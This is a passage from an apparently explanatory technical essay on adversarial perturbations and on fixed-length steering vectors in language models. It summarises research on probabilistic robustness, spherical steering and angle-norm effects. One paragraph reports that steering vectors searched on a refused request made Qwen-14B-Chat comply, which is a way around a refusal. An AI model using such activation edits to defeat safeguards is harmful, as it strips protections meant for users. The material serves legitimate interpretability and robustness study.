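The peak could also occur because the set of images being averaged changes with ε. Suppose two images have robustness radii of 0.2 and 0.48, and the linear formula holds for both. At ε = 0.45, only the first is vulnerable, and the average angle is 26°. At ε = 0.5, the first image's angle falls to 24°, but the second joins the average with an angle of 74°, so the average rises to 49° even though no errors have disappeared. Training at 0.5 may well push many images' nearest errors to just under that distance. Measuring sparsity on the same images at every radius would help separate the two explanations.

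### Random perturbations

In high dimensions, sampling uniformly from a ball is almost the same as sampling uniformly from its sphere, because almost all of the ball's volume lies close to the sphere. For a CIFAR-10 image, half of all perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball have a size within 0.023% of the maximum.

This is true for every norm, but it doesn't justify using only the corners under L∞. A random point in the cube is close to the surface because at least one entry is near its limit, while a typical entry is only halfway to its limit.

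These proportions don't limit an attacker who searches. The ball of radius ε/2 holds only about one part in 10^925 of the volume, but a PGD run that starts at x and takes small steps passes through it before reaching the sphere. Direction also matters, since a random L2 perturbation against a linear classifier typically moves the score by about 1/√d as much as the best perturbation of the same length. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1/55, so a random perturbation of length 0.5 has about the same effect as the best one of length 0.009.

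Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measured this gap for perturbations of a fixed size. For each image, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations of the same L∞ size as the attack and counted the image as broken if any of them changed the label. On a standard ResNet-50 network, attacks broke many more images than the random perturbations did, except at large sizes.

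Rossolini also tested whether a successful attack is a sign of broader weakness. The test biases random noise slightly towards the attack's direction, then rescales the result to the attack's size. On ImageNet, the resulting L2 perturbations are typically about 87° from the attack, compared with 90° for unbiased noise.

| Attack, L2 radius 2 | Images broken | Slightly biased random perturbations that cause errors |
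|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 100% | 6.9% |
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| Rossolini's noise-averaging attack | 97.3% | 26.6% |

PGD causes errors on the most images, but random perturbations biased towards the errors it finds are the least likely to cause errors. A weaker attack can therefore be a better guide to the risk from noise.

Other researchers draw random perturbations from the whole ball. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define probabilistic robustness as the probability that such a perturbation leaves the label correct. They prove that, averaged over images, it is never lower than true robust accuracy over the same ball. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if every perturbation in the ball leaves its label correct, in which case its probabilistic robustness is one. Every other image adds zero to robust accuracy and at least zero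 to probabilistic robustness.

Noise in practice may not be uniform, so Wang and colleagues also search for the distribution that causes the most errors. If a distribution can put all its weight on one perturbation, accuracy under the worst distribution equals robust accuracy. The difference between ball and sphere then matters again, because the worst distribution on the ball can concentrate on an error in the interior.

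Even on balls, robustness to random perturbations need not carry over to smaller radii, because the nesting argument applies to the worst perturbation and not to an average. In the earlier example, the disc of errors takes up 1% of the ball of radius 2 but 2.8% of the ball of radius 1.2.

Adversarially trained networks nevertheless tend to resist random perturbations well. *PRBench* (2025) reports probabilistic robustness above 99% within the ball used in training, and above 93% at larger radii. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks directly for probabilistic robustness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it improves on earlier methods, especially for larger perturbations, but accuracy under PGD is slightly lower.

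Random testing also works without access to a network's gradients. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use it to estimate an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of input noise. The estimate holds with high probability for random noise, but it does not cover the worst perturbation.

### A steering vector of fixed length

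A language model splits text into small units called tokens, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden activation. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher adds to these activations to change the model's output. The activation corresponds to the image x, and the steering vector to δ.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for steering vectors without specifying what the model should do. They add a vector θ at an early layer and look for the θ that most changes the activations at a later layer. For a single prompt, a simple version of the problem is

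maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖² over all θ with ‖θ‖₂ = R.

Here zₜ(θ) is the later activation of token t when the model runs with θ added, and zₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The search starts from a random θ, follows the gradient, and keeps the length of θ at R. Different starts can lead to different vectors, which may produce different behaviours.

Without a limit on length, the search could increase the change just by making θ longer. A ball of radius R would also limit the length, and the search would probably end on the sphere anyway. Fixing the length also makes every vector in an experiment equally long, so differences in their effects come from their directions.

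Mack and Turner expected a small R to have no meaningful effect and a large one to produce gibberish. For most of their examples, they found a value in between that gave varied but fluent text. They suggest trying values from 0.1 to 10. Random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all. These findings come largely from reading outputs rather than measuring fluency at each length.

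In one test, 32 vectors were trained on a request that the model Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal, but a few made the model comply, sometimes as if the request were about a fantasy game. In another test, a vector found from one arithmetic prompt made a smaller model work through problems step by step, and its accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%.

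### What one length shows about shorter vectors

If a search at length R finds a vector that produces a behaviour, then R is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest vector that produces it, just as the size of an attack is an upper bound on r*. The same vector at half the length may have no effect, and a new search at R/2 may find a different direction.

A failed search at length R is even less informative about shorter vectors. Even if vectors of length 10 produce only gibberish, a vector of length 1 may produce a fluent behaviour of interest. Along a single direction, the behaviour can then appear over a range of lengths and disappear beyond it, as errors do in an enclosed region. The search can also miss vectors of length R, since each run may stop at a local maximum. Mack and Turner tried various settings but failed to find a subtle flaw that they had trained into a model.

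The behaviour may still occur on the larger sphere, however. Suppose a vector of length 3 produces it. Adding a vector of length 4 at right angles gives a vector of length 5, and the behaviour may survive if the added vector has little effect, as is often the case with random vectors. But a search for the *largest* change at length 5 would be unlikely to select the combined vector, because others of that length disrupt the activations more. To learn about shorter vectors, researchers need to repeat the search at several lengths and also test scaled-down copies of the vectors they find.

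### Spherical steering keeps a different norm

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) also uses a sphere, but it fixes the length of the activation instead of the length of the added vector. It turns an activation h towards a chosen direction without changing ‖h‖, so its sphere is centred on zero and passes through h, whereas Mack and Turner's sphere is centred on h.

Let h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the chosen direction be (1, 0). The table compares adding a vector of length 2 in that direction with turning h halfway or all the way towards it.

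| Change | New activation | Its length | Length of the added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 0) | (5, 4) | 6.40 | 2 |
| Turn halfway | (4.47, 2.24) | 5 | 2.30 |
| Turn fully | (5, 0) | 5 | 4.47 |

Rotating h by an angle φ is the same as adding a vector of length 2‖h‖ sin(φ/2), a length that varies from token to token. You et al. get their direction from the average difference between activations for true and false answers. They rotate an activation further when it points more strongly towards the false side, and leave it unchanged if it doesn't point that way strongly enough to pass a threshold.

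Spherical steering, which changes an activation's direction but keeps its length constant, is based on the argument that modern language models already normalise the lengths of activations, so direction should carry most of the meaning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on one multiple-choice measure from 34.2% to 50.0%, while adding a fixed vector raised it to 36.0%. On a combined score for truthful and informative written answers, the model scored 48.2% without steering, 49.7% with the added vector and 54.6% with spherical steering. These results don't show that the constant length caused the improvement, because spherical steering also adjusts its strength for each token.

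### Angle and norm compared

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. For sentiment in short film reviews, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% with the full activations, 92.4% after scaling them all to length 1, and 53.4% with their lengths alone. The other models and datasets followed the same pattern, so the direction of an activation carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

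They then rotated each activation until the cosine of its angle to the concept's direction reached a target γ, and multiplied its original length by β, so β = 1 keeps the length the same. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of its value without steering. The last two columns show the change in the steering task's score, in percentage points.

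| γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept, while the length affects how well the model writes. At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer reduces perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but the model is still badly damaged. At γ = 0.3, which gives most of the benefit, length hardly matters. The best length for strong steering could be more than 1.2 times the original, which was the largest value they tried.

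Keeping the length constant was not enough to protect the model. Adding a fixed vector and then restoring each activation's original length gave much the same results as adding the vector alone. At large angles, turning an activation at constant length did more damage than turning it to the same angle by adding a vector and letting its length increase.

These results bear on Mack and Turner's choice of R, although they come from different vectors and models. Adding a vector of fixed length R turns a short activation more than a long one. A vector of length 2, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 5 by 22° but an activation of length 20 by only 6°. At the layer Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of the final prompt token's activation length was 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. A length that works for one model, layer or token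 may therefore be too short or too long for another.
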